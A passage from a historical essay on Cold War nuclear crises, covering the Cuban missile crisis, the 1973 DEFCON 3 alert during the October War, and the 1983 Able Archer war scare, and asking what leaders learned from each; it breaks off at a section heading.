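The civilians learned of the flight only after Maultsby had left Soviet airspace. McNamara heard at 1:41 p.m., an hour and 42 minutes after Maultsby crossed the border, and Kennedy heard four minutes later (National Security Archive, 2008). Maultsby was by then gliding towards Alaska without fuel. "There's always some son of a bitch who doesn't get the word," Kennedy said. Khrushchev told him the next day that the Soviets could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber, "which might push us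 to a fateful step".

Two incidents that summer had already shown that American crews could stray towards Soviet territory by mistake. On 23 August a B-52 carrying nuclear weapons flew some 1,300 miles on a wrong heading and came within 300 miles of Soviet airspace before a radar station corrected its course. A week later a U-2 strayed too, which made Bundy's group nervous about Cuba. Even so, nobody thought to suspend the polar flights during the crisis until after Maultsby's mistake, and by the time McNamara cancelled them another U-2 was already on its way to the Pole.

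The third event involved four diesel submarines that the Soviet Union had sent to Cuban waters, each with one nuclear torpedo. American destroyers were hunting them and dropping small practice charges as a signal to surface. Washington had sent Moscow a description of this signal, but there is no evidence that the description reached the submarines. On the night of 27 October, one of the submarines, B-59, surfaced with flat batteries, foul air and an exhausted captain, Valentin Savitsky.

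The first widely known account came from the head of B-59's radio intercept unit and caused a stir at a conference in Havana in 2002. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* reported it at the time. In this account, Savitsky could not reach Moscow and ordered his crew to assemble the nuclear torpedo while the submarine was still under water. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, told him that the conditions for firing it had not been met, and Savitsky gave way.

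A different account, published by the National Security Archive in 2022, places the danger after the submarine had surfaced. Savitsky climbed the conning tower, saw searchlights, low-flying aircraft and gunfire, and thought war had begun. He ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and calmed Savitsky down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

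Several submariners confirm that Savitsky gave the order, but none of them was on the tower. One of the fullest accounts comes from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded a different submarine. Arkhipov was on the tower, but in 1997, after Savitsky had died, he spoke only of what the captain "could have" done, and avoided the word "nuclear" and any mention of his own part. Morgan concludes that B-59 was further from firing than people had thought. That seems right, although the captain had a nuclear weapon on board and believed he was at war.

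Like the 27th, October 26 was a dangerous day. At 4 a.m., Vandenberg Air Force Base in California launched a test missile into the Pacific without Washington's knowledge. The Air Force was fitting other missiles at the base with nuclear warheads that week. Toton and Scouras acknowledge that nobody knows whether Soviet observers saw the launch.

### The warheads Washington did not know about

When American officials discussed invading Cuba, they assumed the long-range missiles had warheads. They did not know that the Soviet force also had tactical nuclear weapons to use against troops on the beaches. The National Security Archive (2013) counts 98 of these weapons, based on Soviet military documents: 80 warheads for cruise missiles, 12 for short-range Luna rockets and six bombs for aircraft. Morgan gives 104, which includes six warheads for coastal defence missiles. The lower figure is probably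 more reliable, since it matches the cargo the Soviet Union shipped home.

Khrushchev had added the Luna warheads and the bombs in September, after Kennedy publicly warned him not to put offensive weapons in Cuba. Kennedy meant the warning to deter him, but it prompted him to send weapons that made an invasion more dangerous. Because Khrushchev kept these weapons secret, they could not deter an invasion.

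American photographs showed the Lunas by 25 October, and the director of the CIA told Kennedy the next day that they could carry nuclear warheads, but nobody followed this up. The last of the tactical warheads left Cuba on 1 December 1962. American officials did not learn that the warheads had been there until January 1992, when General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped to plan the deployment, mentioned them at a conference in Havana. McNamara, who was present, was astonished.

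Historians disagree about who had the authority to order the use of the Soviet tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba. The Soviet Defence Ministry drafted an order letting commanders there use them if the United States attacked and they could not reach Moscow, but the minister never signed it. Gribkov and others said that he had given the same permission orally. On 27 October Moscow sent a cable forbidding any use without its orders, which suggests that it thought the commanders might otherwise use them. The commanders were physically able to do so, since the cruise missile warheads had no locks.

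Morgan thinks that an invasion would probably have led to nuclear use. This is convincing, because the Soviet troops were heavily outnumbered and had placed cruise missiles within range of the American naval base at Guantánamo. Morgan also says that Kennedy meant to order an invasion, along with air strikes, if Khrushchev refused to settle. That is less certain, given how hard Kennedy had worked that Saturday to find a trade.

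### Eleven and a half hours

Khrushchev's first letter to Kennedy took about eleven and a half hours to get from the American embassy in Moscow to the White House. According to the State Department text reproduced in *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), a messenger delivered it to the embassy at 4:43 p.m. (9:43 a.m. in Washington). The embassy translated it and cabled it home, and the White House received it at 9:15 that night. *In Case of Emergency* (Maranzani, 2013) gives the more common figure of over twelve hours.

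The two leaders avoided the delay by communicating through radio and the press. Khrushchev broadcast his acceptance on 28 October, and Kennedy replied that afternoon, explaining in his telegram that he was answering at once even though the official text had not arrived. Their only fast channel was public, so the secret part of the deal had to go through Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin in person.

The idea of a direct link was older than the crisis. *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, a State Department history, records that the United States proposed "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government in April 1962, and that the Soviet Union made a similar proposal that July. But both proposals were part of much larger plans for general disarmament, which were making no progress. In December 1962 the United States suggested that governments could adopt such measures one at a time. The two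 countries signed a memorandum in Geneva on 20 June 1963, and the link was working by 30 August.

The hotline was a teleprinter link, not the red telephone shown in films. The main circuit was a telegraph line from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, so each government translated what it received. Under the agreement (Federation of American Scientists, *Memorandum of Understanding*, 1963), each country was to give the other four sets of teleprinters in its own alphabet. The United States also sold the Soviet Union the encoding machines, and each side used its embassy to deliver the tapes the other needed to decode its messages.

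Each government promised to keep the link running continuously and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. The memorandum said only that the link was for "use in time of emergency". The Americans had argued against listing the emergencies in advance, though they thought the link should be reserved for military crises that moved too fast for ordinary diplomacy.

A faster link would have saved Kennedy most of the eleven and a half hours, but it would have done much less about the other dangers of October. On the 24th, it would have brought Khrushchev's defiant letter sooner, but Khrushchev would still have had to choose to say that his ships were turning back. It would not have helped McNamara learn about Maultsby sooner, because that delay was inside the American military. General David Burchinal later remembered McNamara rushing out of a meeting on the day of Maultsby's flight, shouting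 that the president must get on the hotline to Moscow, which did not yet exist.

### From American University to the test ban

Kennedy's best-known statement of what he had learned was a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, ten days before the hotline memorandum. He asked Americans to re-examine their own attitudes to the Soviet Union and the Cold War. He said nuclear powers must avoid confrontations that force an opponent into "a choice of either a humiliating retreat or a nuclear war". He also announced that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union would hold talks in Moscow on a nuclear test ban, and that the United States would not test in the atmosphere again so long as other countries did not.

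Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full. Khrushchev reportedly told Averell Harriman, the American negotiator, that it was the best by any president since Franklin Roosevelt. On 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests.

Underground tests had been the obstacle to a full test ban for years. Seismic instruments could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so Washington wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Moscow thought inspectors would be spies and would allow only two or three visits a year, while the Americans had reduced their demand to seven. Tests in the air, in space or under water were much easier to detect from outside, so a ban on only those tests needed no inspectors. The negotiators met on 15 July and had a text ten days later. The three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, the US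 Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, and it came into force on 10 October.

In August 1962, before the missile crisis, the United States and Britain offered a ban on much the same terms as the 1963 test ban treaty, and the Soviet Union turned it down. The treaty is often presented as a product of the crisis, and the timing fits. The crisis may have persuaded Khrushchev to accept a ban, but by the summer of 1963 he had other reasons too. The Soviet Union had recently completed a large series of atmospheric tests. His quarrel with China had become bitter, and the treaty isolated Beijing, which refused to sign. Fear of radioactive fallout had also made atmospheric testing unpopular around the world.

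The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not slow the arms race. The Joint Chiefs supported it on condition that the United States kept testing vigorously underground, and the superpowers carried out more tests in the decades after the treaty than they had before it. This is a modest result by the strict standard for complex learning, because the two governments had changed how they tested weapons and how they talked to each other but still wanted larger and better arsenals.

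### What the leaders and their militaries concluded

Kennedy came out of the crisis with less trust in military advice. He told two aides that the "brass hats" had one great advantage: if he did what they wanted, nobody would be alive afterwards to tell them they were wrong. The crisis also seems to have confirmed his view that an opponent needs a way out. He had acted on that view in the deal over the Jupiter missiles before he stated it in a speech.

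Khrushchev was frightened by the danger he had helped create. On 27 October he learned that his officers had shot down a plane against his orders. He also heard that Castro was urging him to launch a full nuclear strike on the United States if it invaded Cuba. He later wrote to his ambassador in Havana that Castro's message had influenced his decision to accept Kennedy's terms.

One Soviet lesson is unusually well documented because the policy changed within three weeks. In early November Moscow still planned to leave the tactical warheads in Cuba, and its envoy, Anastas Mikoyan, proposed handing them over once the Cubans had trained with them. Then Castro ordered his gunners to fire on American aircraft and told his representative at the United Nations that Cuba possessed tactical nuclear weapons and should keep them. Mikoyan decided that the weapons had to leave Cuba. He suggested telling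 Castro that an "unpublished law" prevented the Soviet Union from giving nuclear weapons to other countries, and Moscow agreed. The telegrams show the original plan, the experience that changed it and the new plan, which makes them better evidence of learning than most of the record. However, American pressure to remove the bombers was also narrowing Moscow's options.

The armed forces mostly concluded that they had done well. Toton and Scouras quote a Defense Department assessment that praised an "exemplary degree of professional competence and skill" and an Air Force study that called the service's performance "outstanding". The official history of Maultsby's unit described his flight as "100 per cent successful".

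Soviet officers were more critical of their superiors. Major General Igor Statsenko, who commanded the missile division, complained in his report about poor reconnaissance, bad camouflage and planners who knew nothing about local conditions. But the submarine commanders did not mention what happened on B-59 in the report they drafted in December 1962. Etheredge found the same problem after the Bay of Pigs, with subordinates keeping quiet about what their superiors most need to know.

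### Lessons from half the story

Many officials in Moscow blamed the retreat on nuclear inferiority. Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, is said to have told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to them again. Within about ten years the Soviet Union had caught up in intercontinental missiles. Khrushchev had already reorganised the missile programme before October, but the crisis gave his successors a strong argument for funding it.

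The argument was probably mistaken. Nye cites Bundy's later judgement that a few Soviet bombs had been enough to deter Washington, despite overwhelming American superiority in numbers. Kennedy was not willing to lose even one city. Khrushchev lacked ships and troops in the Caribbean, and missiles in Siberia would not have made up for that. Parity may have had one advantage, since a Soviet leader who felt less inferior had less reason to gamble.

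Americans drew the opposite lesson, that carefully measured pressure works. The historian and Kennedy aide Arthur Schlesinger praised the president's handling of the crisis as "matchlessly calibrated". An essay at the National Security Archive traces this idea's influence from the "calibrated" escalation of the Vietnam War to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The same essay notes that hardliners in Hanoi saw Soviet weakness in Cuba and decided to step up the war in South Vietnam.

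The secrecy about the Jupiters helps explain the American mistake, because anyone who did not know about the trade would naturally think that pressure alone had worked. Lyndon Johnson, who escalated the war in Vietnam as president, is not on Morgan's list of the eight people Kennedy told. But McNamara, Bundy and Rusk are on it, and they supported the escalation too, so knowing about the trade was evidently not enough to prevent the mistake.

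McNamara eventually changed his mind. By the mid-1980s he was questioning whether anyone could manage a nuclear crisis, according to the Cold War International History Project (2024). At a 1989 conference in Moscow, which the Los Angeles Times covered in *Participants Meet in Moscow*, he accepted that a Cuban or Soviet official in 1962 would have seen considerable evidence that the United States meant to invade, although he insisted that Kennedy had never intended to. He still had not heard about the tactical warheads by then, 26 years after the crisis.

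The story of B-59 took even longer to come out. A Russian newspaper published a version in 1995, but few people outside Russia noticed until 2002. Kennedy, who was killed in November 1963, had agreed to the hotline and the test ban without knowing either story.

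## The nuclear alert of October 1973

Between 1971 and 1973 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in writing to many of the rules they had lacked during the Cuban missile crisis. Both governments were pursuing détente, an easing of tension. Leonid Brezhnev now led the Soviet Union, and President Richard Nixon ran American foreign policy with Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser and, from September 1973, also his secretary of state. A war in the Middle East tested the agreements less than four months after the two governments signed the last one.

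### The rules on paper

- Accidents Measures Agreement, September 1971. Each side had to guard its nuclear weapons against accidental or unauthorised use. It had to tell the other at once about any unexplained nuclear incident that might start a war, or any unidentified object that its missile-warning systems picked up. It also had to announce missile tests that would leave its own territory in the other's direction.
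- Incidents at Sea Agreement, May 1972. After years of collisions and dangerous manoeuvres, the two navies agreed to stay out of the way of each other's formations, to signal their movements and to stop aiming weapons at each other's ships in mock attacks. Their officers were to review the agreement every year.
- SALT I, May 1972, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. A treaty allowed each side two sites for shooting down ballistic missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A separate five-year agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, though not the number of warheads on each missile. Each side would check on the other by satellite, and neither would interfere.
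- Basic Principles of Relations, May 1972. Both governments promised restraint and said they would do their utmost to avoid military confrontations. They agreed that seeking "unilateral advantage at the expense of the other" was inconsistent with these aims.
- Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, June 1973. In Article II they promised not to threaten or use force, against each other or anyone else, where this might endanger peace. Under Article IV, if a risk of nuclear conflict seemed to arise, they had to begin urgent consultations immediately.

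A naval officer could tell whether a Soviet destroyer had aimed its guns at his ship, but it was much harder to tell whether a government was seeking unilateral advantage, and each government judged that for itself.

The day after signing the 1973 agreement, Brezhnev tried to consult Nixon about the Middle East. According to *The October War and U.S. Policy* (Burr, 2003), Brezhnev kept Nixon and Kissinger up late in California on 23 June, warning that war might break out in the region unless the superpowers pushed for negotiations. Nixon agreed that the matter was urgent but would not decide anything that evening. Kissinger privately noted that it was typical of the Soviets to spring things on them at the last moment.

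Egypt and Syria told Soviet ambassadors on 3 and 4 October 1973 that they were about to attack Israel. The Soviet Union flew its officials' families home but did not warn the United States.

### A ceasefire with "slippage"

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October to recover land it had taken in 1967. The Soviet Union supplied them by air, and the United States supplied Israel. By the third week Israeli troops had crossed the Suez Canal and were threatening to surround Egypt's Third Army, which had about 20,000 soldiers. Kissinger flew to Moscow and agreed a ceasefire with Brezhnev, and the UN Security Council approved it on 22 October.

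Kissinger then undermined the ceasefire. To make up for a four-hour delay in his messages to Israel from Moscow, he told the Israelis that he could accept their taking "slightly longer" to stop. *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, an official Defense Department history, recounts that he stopped in Tel Aviv on the way home and told the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, that Washington would not protest violently if something happened overnight while he was flying. He expected a few hours of violations. The Israelis kept going and completed the encirclement. Kissinger later wrote of a "sinking feeling" that he had emboldened them.

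Brezhnev suspected that Washington and Israel had made a deal in Tel Aviv. On 23 October he used the hotline to demand that Washington make Israel stop. In one message, which the State Department published as *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*, he wrote, "Why this treachery was allowed by Israel is more obvious to you." That afternoon Kissinger described the trouble to his staff as a "little flap".

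The Basic Principles had little effect on any of this. In Tel Aviv, Kissinger had told Meir that American strategy was to keep "the Arabs down and the Russians down". Burr points out that Moscow was not observing the principle either.

### The night of 24 October

On 24 October the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, publicly asked the two superpowers to send troops to enforce the ceasefire. Kissinger told Dobrynin, still the Soviet ambassador, that the United States would veto the idea. At 9:35 that evening Dobrynin telephoned with a letter from Brezhnev, now published as *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*. It proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union send troops together. If Washington refused, Moscow would face "the necessity urgently to consider the question of taking appropriate steps unilaterally".

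Nixon was in no state to deal with the crisis. Four days earlier he had forced out the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal, and Congress was moving towards impeachment. That evening he had told Kissinger that his enemies wanted to kill him and might succeed. Kissinger asked Alexander Haig, the White House chief of staff, whether to wake the president, and Haig said no. Both men thought the Soviets were exploiting Watergate, and Kissinger said, "I don't think they would have taken on a functioning president."

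Seven officials, none of them elected, met in the White House Situation Room at about 10:40 p.m. The vice-president had resigned two weeks earlier, and Congress had not yet confirmed his successor. Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, reported that seven Soviet airborne divisions were on alert and that the Soviet airlift had suddenly stopped, as if to free the aircraft to carry troops. At 11:41 p.m. Moorer ordered American forces worldwide to DEFCON 3.

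DEFCON, short for "defense readiness condition", is the American military's alert scale, which it had also used during the Cuban missile crisis. It runs from 5, for ordinary peacetime, down to 1, for war. Level 3 was the highest peacetime alert for nuclear units, and level 2 meant they were ready for imminent use. Commands can be at different levels. In 1962, Strategic Air Command prepared to go to level 2, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the record, October 24*. In 1973 it went no further than level 3, and commanders cancelled leave, prepared more bombers than usual for rapid take-off and raised the readiness of the missile silos.

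The group worried that Moscow might not notice in time, so it also alerted the 82nd Airborne Division, recalled 75 B-52 bombers from Guam and sent aircraft carriers towards the eastern Mediterranean. Yet Kissinger hoped to keep the alert secret from the American public. James Schlesinger, the defense secretary, thought this was absurd, because reservists all over the country would be getting telephone calls. Kissinger heard about the alert on the radio the next morning. The National Security Archive noted that the Air Force was still concealing the alert in a history released in 2009.

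Nixon told reporters on 26 October that he had ordered the alert "shortly after midnight", and the Nixon Foundation (2014), citing his memoirs, also credits him with the decision. But Moorer's order had gone out before midnight. Schlesinger remembered Haig leaving the room and returning with the president's decisions. The Defense Department history suggests that either Haig only pretended to consult Nixon or Schlesinger misremembered. The best evidence of Nixon's role is a telephone call at 10:20 p.m., in which Kissinger told Haig that he had not spoken to Nixon because "He would just start charging around". Nixon probably slept through the decision and approved it in the morning.

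The cause of the alert is also in some doubt. After the CIA declassified its briefings for Nixon, the news agency JTA reported that American intelligence had suspected the Soviet Union of shipping nuclear weapons to Egypt. This suspicion may have added to the alarm, but the discussion described in the official history was mostly about Brezhnev's letter and the airborne divisions.

### At sea

Schlesinger told reporters that the Soviet naval presence in the Mediterranean had doubled. By the end of October the Soviet squadron had more than ninety ships, compared with about sixty American ones. From 26 October it rehearsed attacks on American carriers, using the real carriers as targets. The fleets were so close together that whichever fired first might have crippled the other. This created an incentive to strike first, which second-strike forces were supposed to remove on land.

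The rehearsals seemed to conflict with the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which banned mock attacks. Even so, there was no serious collision or exchange of fire, and Admiral Worth Bagley, who commanded American naval forces in Europe, later said that the Soviet ships seemed to be trying to avoid an incident. The agreement probably helped, since it gave captains on both sides common signals and a common idea of what counted as a provocation.

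### Moscow decides not to answer

American officials had misread Brezhnev's letter. Kissinger thought that hardliners had pushed Brezhnev into making the threat, but Brezhnev had added it himself as a bluff to make Washington restrain Israel. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who worked with the leadership during the war, recalled that no one in the Politburo intended to send troops or expected an American military response. The Soviet leaders barely understood Watergate, so they could hardly have been exploiting it.

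They were also badly informed. Communications problems delayed their news from the front, and they seem to have thought a major Israeli offensive was still under way when, according to American reports, the fighting had died down.

When the Politburo discussed the alert on 25 October, some members wanted to mobilise Soviet forces. Alexei Kosygin, the prime minister, argued that it made no sense to fight the United States over Egypt and Syria. Brezhnev decided to do nothing, saying of Nixon, "Let him cool down and explain the nuclear alert first." According to the Defense Department history, he did not want to ruin détente or repeat Khrushchev's brinkmanship, and he wondered whether Nixon's nerves had given way. Brezhnev was himself exhausted and taking sleeping pills, according to Radchenko (2018). *Stumbling Toward Armageddon*, the paper in which Radchenko reports this, attributes the danger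 to bad crisis management and the escape partly to luck.

Dobrynin thought the alert was mostly for show. In his *Supplement to the Record of a Conversation with Kissinger's Deputy, Scowcroft*, he told Moscow that the White House wanted to distract people from Israel's conduct and from Watergate. Kissinger had encouraged this view by telling him on the telephone that "domestic considerations" lay behind the alert. Kissinger then told reporters at noon that it was a symptom of the country's condition that anyone could suggest such a motive.

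Dobrynin proposed publicly demanding an explanation under Article IV. Brezhnev's reply that day did not mention the alert. Dobrynin's *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger* for 25 October gives its text, in which Brezhnev said he had sent 70 observers to Cairo and offered to work with the American observers. Kissinger was clearly pleased, and admitted he had hoped for such a reaction but had not been sure he would get it.

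### Crisis management or a bad habit?

One could present the alert as a product of nuclear learning. The United States chose steps that it could easily reverse, and in its reply to Brezhnev it offered a small joint group of unarmed observers instead of troops. Kissinger asked Schlesinger to keep the alert going only until midnight on 25 October. Brezhnev did not pursue the matter, and the crisis ended sooner than the Cuban missile crisis, which had taken Kennedy and Khrushchev thirteen days to resolve.

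Brezhnev's restraint is the strongest evidence of learning in this case, because he had Khrushchev's failure in mind and overruled colleagues who wanted to respond to the alert. His earlier threat, which he had no plan to carry out, weakens that evidence.

The American part is less convincing. Kissinger thought the alert had succeeded, but Moscow was not planning an intervention for it to stop. Diplomacy also helped to end the crisis. During the night Washington sent a message to Cairo. According to the State Department's *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973*, Kissinger meant it to make Sadat withdraw his invitation to Soviet troops. Egypt asked for an international force instead, and the Security Council created one without American or Soviet troops. Kissinger then pressed Israel. "You will not be permitted to destroy the army," he told its ambassador on 26 October, and the next morning Israel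 agreed to let supplies through to the Third Army.

This was much of what Brezhnev had wanted, so Soviet officials could believe that their threat to intervene had forced Washington to restrain Israel. American officials could believe that their alert had kept Soviet troops out, and both sides might have concluded that threats work.

Nixon and Kissinger had used a nuclear alert before, in October 1969, when they secretly raised the readiness of American nuclear forces to put pressure on Moscow over Vietnam. Nye describes a "usability paradox", in which weapons that nobody could ever use would not deter anyone. Raising an alert can make them seem a little more usable. The motives in 1973 were not purely defensive. William Quandt, who was then on Kissinger's staff and thought Brezhnev's letter was a bluff, later said that "we wanted to teach him a lesson".

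Washington put its nuclear forces on alert without first consulting Moscow, despite its duty to do so under Article IV. It answered Brezhnev at 5:40 a.m., eight hours after Dobrynin's call and six hours after ordering the alert, and accused Moscow of threatening to violate Article II and the Basic Principles. Dobrynin first heard about the alert on the radio, and most of the NATO allies waited more than seven hours to be told. The purpose of Article IV was surely to have the two governments talk before an alert, though one could argue that the exchange of letters was itself a consultation.

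The agreements also bound only two of the governments that mattered. Quandt (2023) contrasts 1973 with Cuba, noting that Sadat and Meir made decisions as important as the superpowers'. Castro was a problem for Khrushchev in 1962, but he did not command an army that could restart the crisis whenever it advanced.

### Repairs

Nixon's press conference on 26 October nearly caused more trouble, because he described the crisis as the most difficult since Cuba and boasted of his firmness with Brezhnev. Haig rang Dobrynin that evening to say the remarks were "very much overdrawn", according to the National Security Archive's *TELCON General Haig / Amb. Dobrynin*. Four days later Nixon met Dobrynin at Camp David for more than two and a half hours. According to Dobrynin's record of a conversation on 4 November, Kissinger conceded that rushing into the alert had been a "significant mistake".

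Kissinger was trying to mend relations, so this is weak evidence of what he really thought. In a note of 27 October, Dobrynin observed that the White House was almost apologetic in private while letting Americans believe that the president's firmness had averted a serious crisis. As with the Jupiter missiles in 1962, the public was led to believe that pressure had worked.

The arms talks survived the alert. In July 1974 the two governments signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests and cut the permitted missile-defence sites from two to one each. That November, according to a State Department *Editorial Note*, Brezhnev and the new president, Gerald Ford, discussed a treaty on how to respond if a third country attacked either side with nuclear weapons, but no treaty resulted. The two governments made no rule about alerts, so either could still put its nuclear forces on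 higher alert without telling the other first.

The United States did not raise its forces worldwide to DEFCON 3 again during the Cold War. In *Crisis Stability in Soviet-American Strategic Relations*, written in the late 1980s, Hermann noted that the superpowers had stopped having such confrontations, but thought it "premature" to conclude that they had learned to avoid them. Their leaders spoke often about the horror of nuclear war and much less about the danger of crises. Hermann thought that past restraint had come mainly from the provoked side choosing not to escalate, as Brezhnev did in 1973, and that no one could rely on this when vital interests were at stake.

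## Able Archer and the war scare of 1983

By the early 1980s détente had collapsed. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the United States never ratified SALT II, the next treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Ronald Reagan became president in 1981 and began a large military build-up. Brezhnev died in November 1982, and Yuri Andropov, who had run the KGB for most of the previous fifteen years, succeeded him. Most of the Americans who had learned to deal with Moscow under Nixon had left office, and Reagan and Andropov never met.

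Some historians think the superpowers came closer to nuclear war in November 1983 than at any time since the Cuban missile crisis. Others think Soviet leaders hardly noticed anything unusual that month. American leaders certainly didn't, which makes the case difficult to reconcile with the view that people learn from crises.

### Six minutes

In 1979 NATO decided to put two new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe, a slow cruise missile and the fast Pershing II, in response to the Soviet SS-20s that already threatened the region. According to documents published by the National Security Archive (2018), Andropov told a West German politician that a Pershing II could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes, compared with thirty for a missile fired from the United States. Washington said the Pershing II had a range of 1,800 kilometres and could not reach Moscow, but Soviet specialists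 estimated its range at 2,500 kilometres and thought it could.

Dmitry Ustinov, the Soviet defence minister, called the new missiles a means of carrying out a "decapitation strike", which would kill the Soviet leaders before they could order retaliation. Even a well-protected second-strike force deters only if someone is alive to order its use. The Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in missile numbers since 1962, but that did nothing to solve this problem.

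The US Navy added to the tension. From early in Reagan's first term, its ships sailed close to Soviet waters and sent aircraft towards the border, turning them back at the last minute. In the spring of 1983, carrier aircraft practised bombing a Soviet military site on an island north of Japan. According to a National Security Agency history quoted by the National Security Archive, "these actions were calculated to induce paranoia, and they did." Unlike Maultsby, who had strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake in 1962, these pilots flew at the border on purpose. Andropov responded by ordering his forces to shoot down intruders.

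### The KGB watches for war

In 1981, while still at the KGB, Andropov told its officers that their main objective was "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy", above all for a nuclear strike. The resulting programme was called RYAN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". In February 1983 the KGB sent its stations abroad a list of things to watch, including missile depots, blood banks and the activities of church leaders. Officers had to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new.

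*The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles) lists other indicators that analysts considered, such as unusually full car parks at government buildings, museums closing to move their collections and the mass slaughter of livestock. A computer was to weigh the evidence. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) reports that the computer held some 40,000 weighted factors and calculated that by 1984 Soviet power had fallen to 45 per cent of American power.

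The KGB's London station shows how such a system could mislead the people who built it. Oleg Gordievsky, an officer there, was secretly working for Britain. None of his colleagues who worked on RYAN believed an attack was close, but they sent alarming reports because Moscow wanted warnings.

Miles argues that RYAN was still a research project in 1983. The KGB had housed it in a research institute, and the Soviet bloc's intelligence services did not finalise the list of 292 indicators until 1986. Markus Wolf, the East German spy chief, thought it a "burdensome waste of time". This is good evidence that no Soviet leader would have started a war because of RYAN's computer, but weaker evidence that the programme was harmless, since the demands for reports had already gone out.

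### Two mistakes in September

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace on its way from New York to Seoul. All 269 people on board died. The head of KGB foreign intelligence told the East Germans that everything had pointed to a spy plane. Andropov publicly blamed the American secret services, and some Soviet officials decided that Washington had arranged the incident to make sure the deployment of the new missiles went ahead.

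Soviet memoirs generally treat the shooting down of the airliner, rather than anything in November, as the most dangerous episode since the Cuban missile crisis. It also led to simple learning. On 24 November, less than three months later, the Politburo decided that Soviet forces would not shoot down a foreign aircraft that strayed in the same way again.

The second mistake was a false alarm on 26 September, when a Soviet satellite system that had been in service for about a year reported a mass launch of American missiles. Soviet leaders would have had at most 25 minutes before the missiles arrived. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, decided the alarm was false, and the General Staff accepted his judgement at once.

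Miles takes this as a sign that Soviet commanders did not really expect an attack, because frightened men would have questioned Petrov's decision. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, suggests that the episode may reveal more about nuclear stability than Able Archer does. That seems right, because the episode showed how Soviet officers acted when their equipment indicated that war had begun. But it happened only once, and nobody knows whether Petrov and his superiors would have been as calm six weeks later, with part of the Soviet air force on alert. Petrov's story became widely known only in the 1990s, so nobody in Washington could learn from it at the time.

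### What NATO rehearsed

Able Archer was a command-post exercise that NATO held every autumn at the end of a larger series of manoeuvres called Autumn Forge. Headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons but sent no armies into the field. The 1983 scenario, recounted in Miles (2021), *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, began with a war among proxies in the Middle East that spread to Europe. On 4 November the imaginary Soviet army crossed into West Germany and used chemical weapons. NATO replied in kind, then with nuclear strikes on East European cities, and finally with an all-out nuclear attack.

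Even the dates of the exercise are disputed. The American inquiry of 1990 gave them as 7–11 November, while a British intelligence summary gave 2–11 November. A letter in Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) rejects the longer period, citing an Air Force report written soon after the exercise.

The 1983 exercises had several new features. According to the British summary, reprinted by the National Security Archive, NATO had substantially changed its procedures and message formats for going from conventional to nuclear war. Earlier exercises had begun with all forces on General Alert, but Able Archer 83 moved them there on paper, through each stage from normal readiness, as a real crisis might. Jones and colleagues add that some American crews taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads, and that Autumn Forge had included a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American soldiers.

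Miles reports that, as a precaution, the National Security Council kept Reagan, Vice-President Bush and the Joint Chiefs out of the exercise to make clear that it was only a rehearsal.

### The Soviet alert

The best evidence of Soviet military activity comes from intercepted signals. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, described them in a January 1989 memorandum that the State Department published in 2021. On the evening of 2 November, Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert. Each regiment had orders to arm one squadron and keep it ready to take off within thirty minutes. If every regiment complied, at least 108 aircraft were armed and ready. One squadron asked to fly without its jamming equipment because of a weight and balance problem, and Perroots's analysts concluded that it was loading weapons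 it had never carried before.

A second report, dated 2 December, was more worrying. The chief of the Soviet air forces had put the 4th Air Army, in Poland, on an alert that included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990) adds that helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and that the Soviet air force stopped all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November. Viktor Yesin, a Soviet missile officer, later said that the SS-20 forces had also gone on combat alert, but CIA reviewers had seen no such alert outside the air units.

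On 5 November Perroots told his commander, General Billy Minter, that something unusual was happening in East Germany. Minter asked whether to raise the readiness of American forces. Perroots advised him to wait because the evidence was too thin. He was later unsure what he would have advised if he had seen the report from Poland. Gordievsky had by then told the British that KGB analysts expected a real attack to begin from State Orange, the NATO alert stage the exercise was simulating. A real American alert would have looked very much like what the KGB was watching for.

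Perroots's decision had a similar effect to Brezhnev's decision not to answer an American alert in 1973. Unlike Brezhnev, however, Perroots did not know what he was declining to answer, and the Advisory Board called his advice "fortuitous, if ill-informed".

During the exercise, Reagan's daily intelligence briefing did not mention it or the Soviet response. The Defense Intelligence Agency took a week to report that Soviet aircraft had stopped flying, partly because a weekend and the 7 November holiday could have explained the pause. The hotline was working, and the 1973 agreement still obliged the two governments to consult if a risk of nuclear war arose, but neither could help while American leaders did not know there was anything to discuss.

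### What Moscow believed

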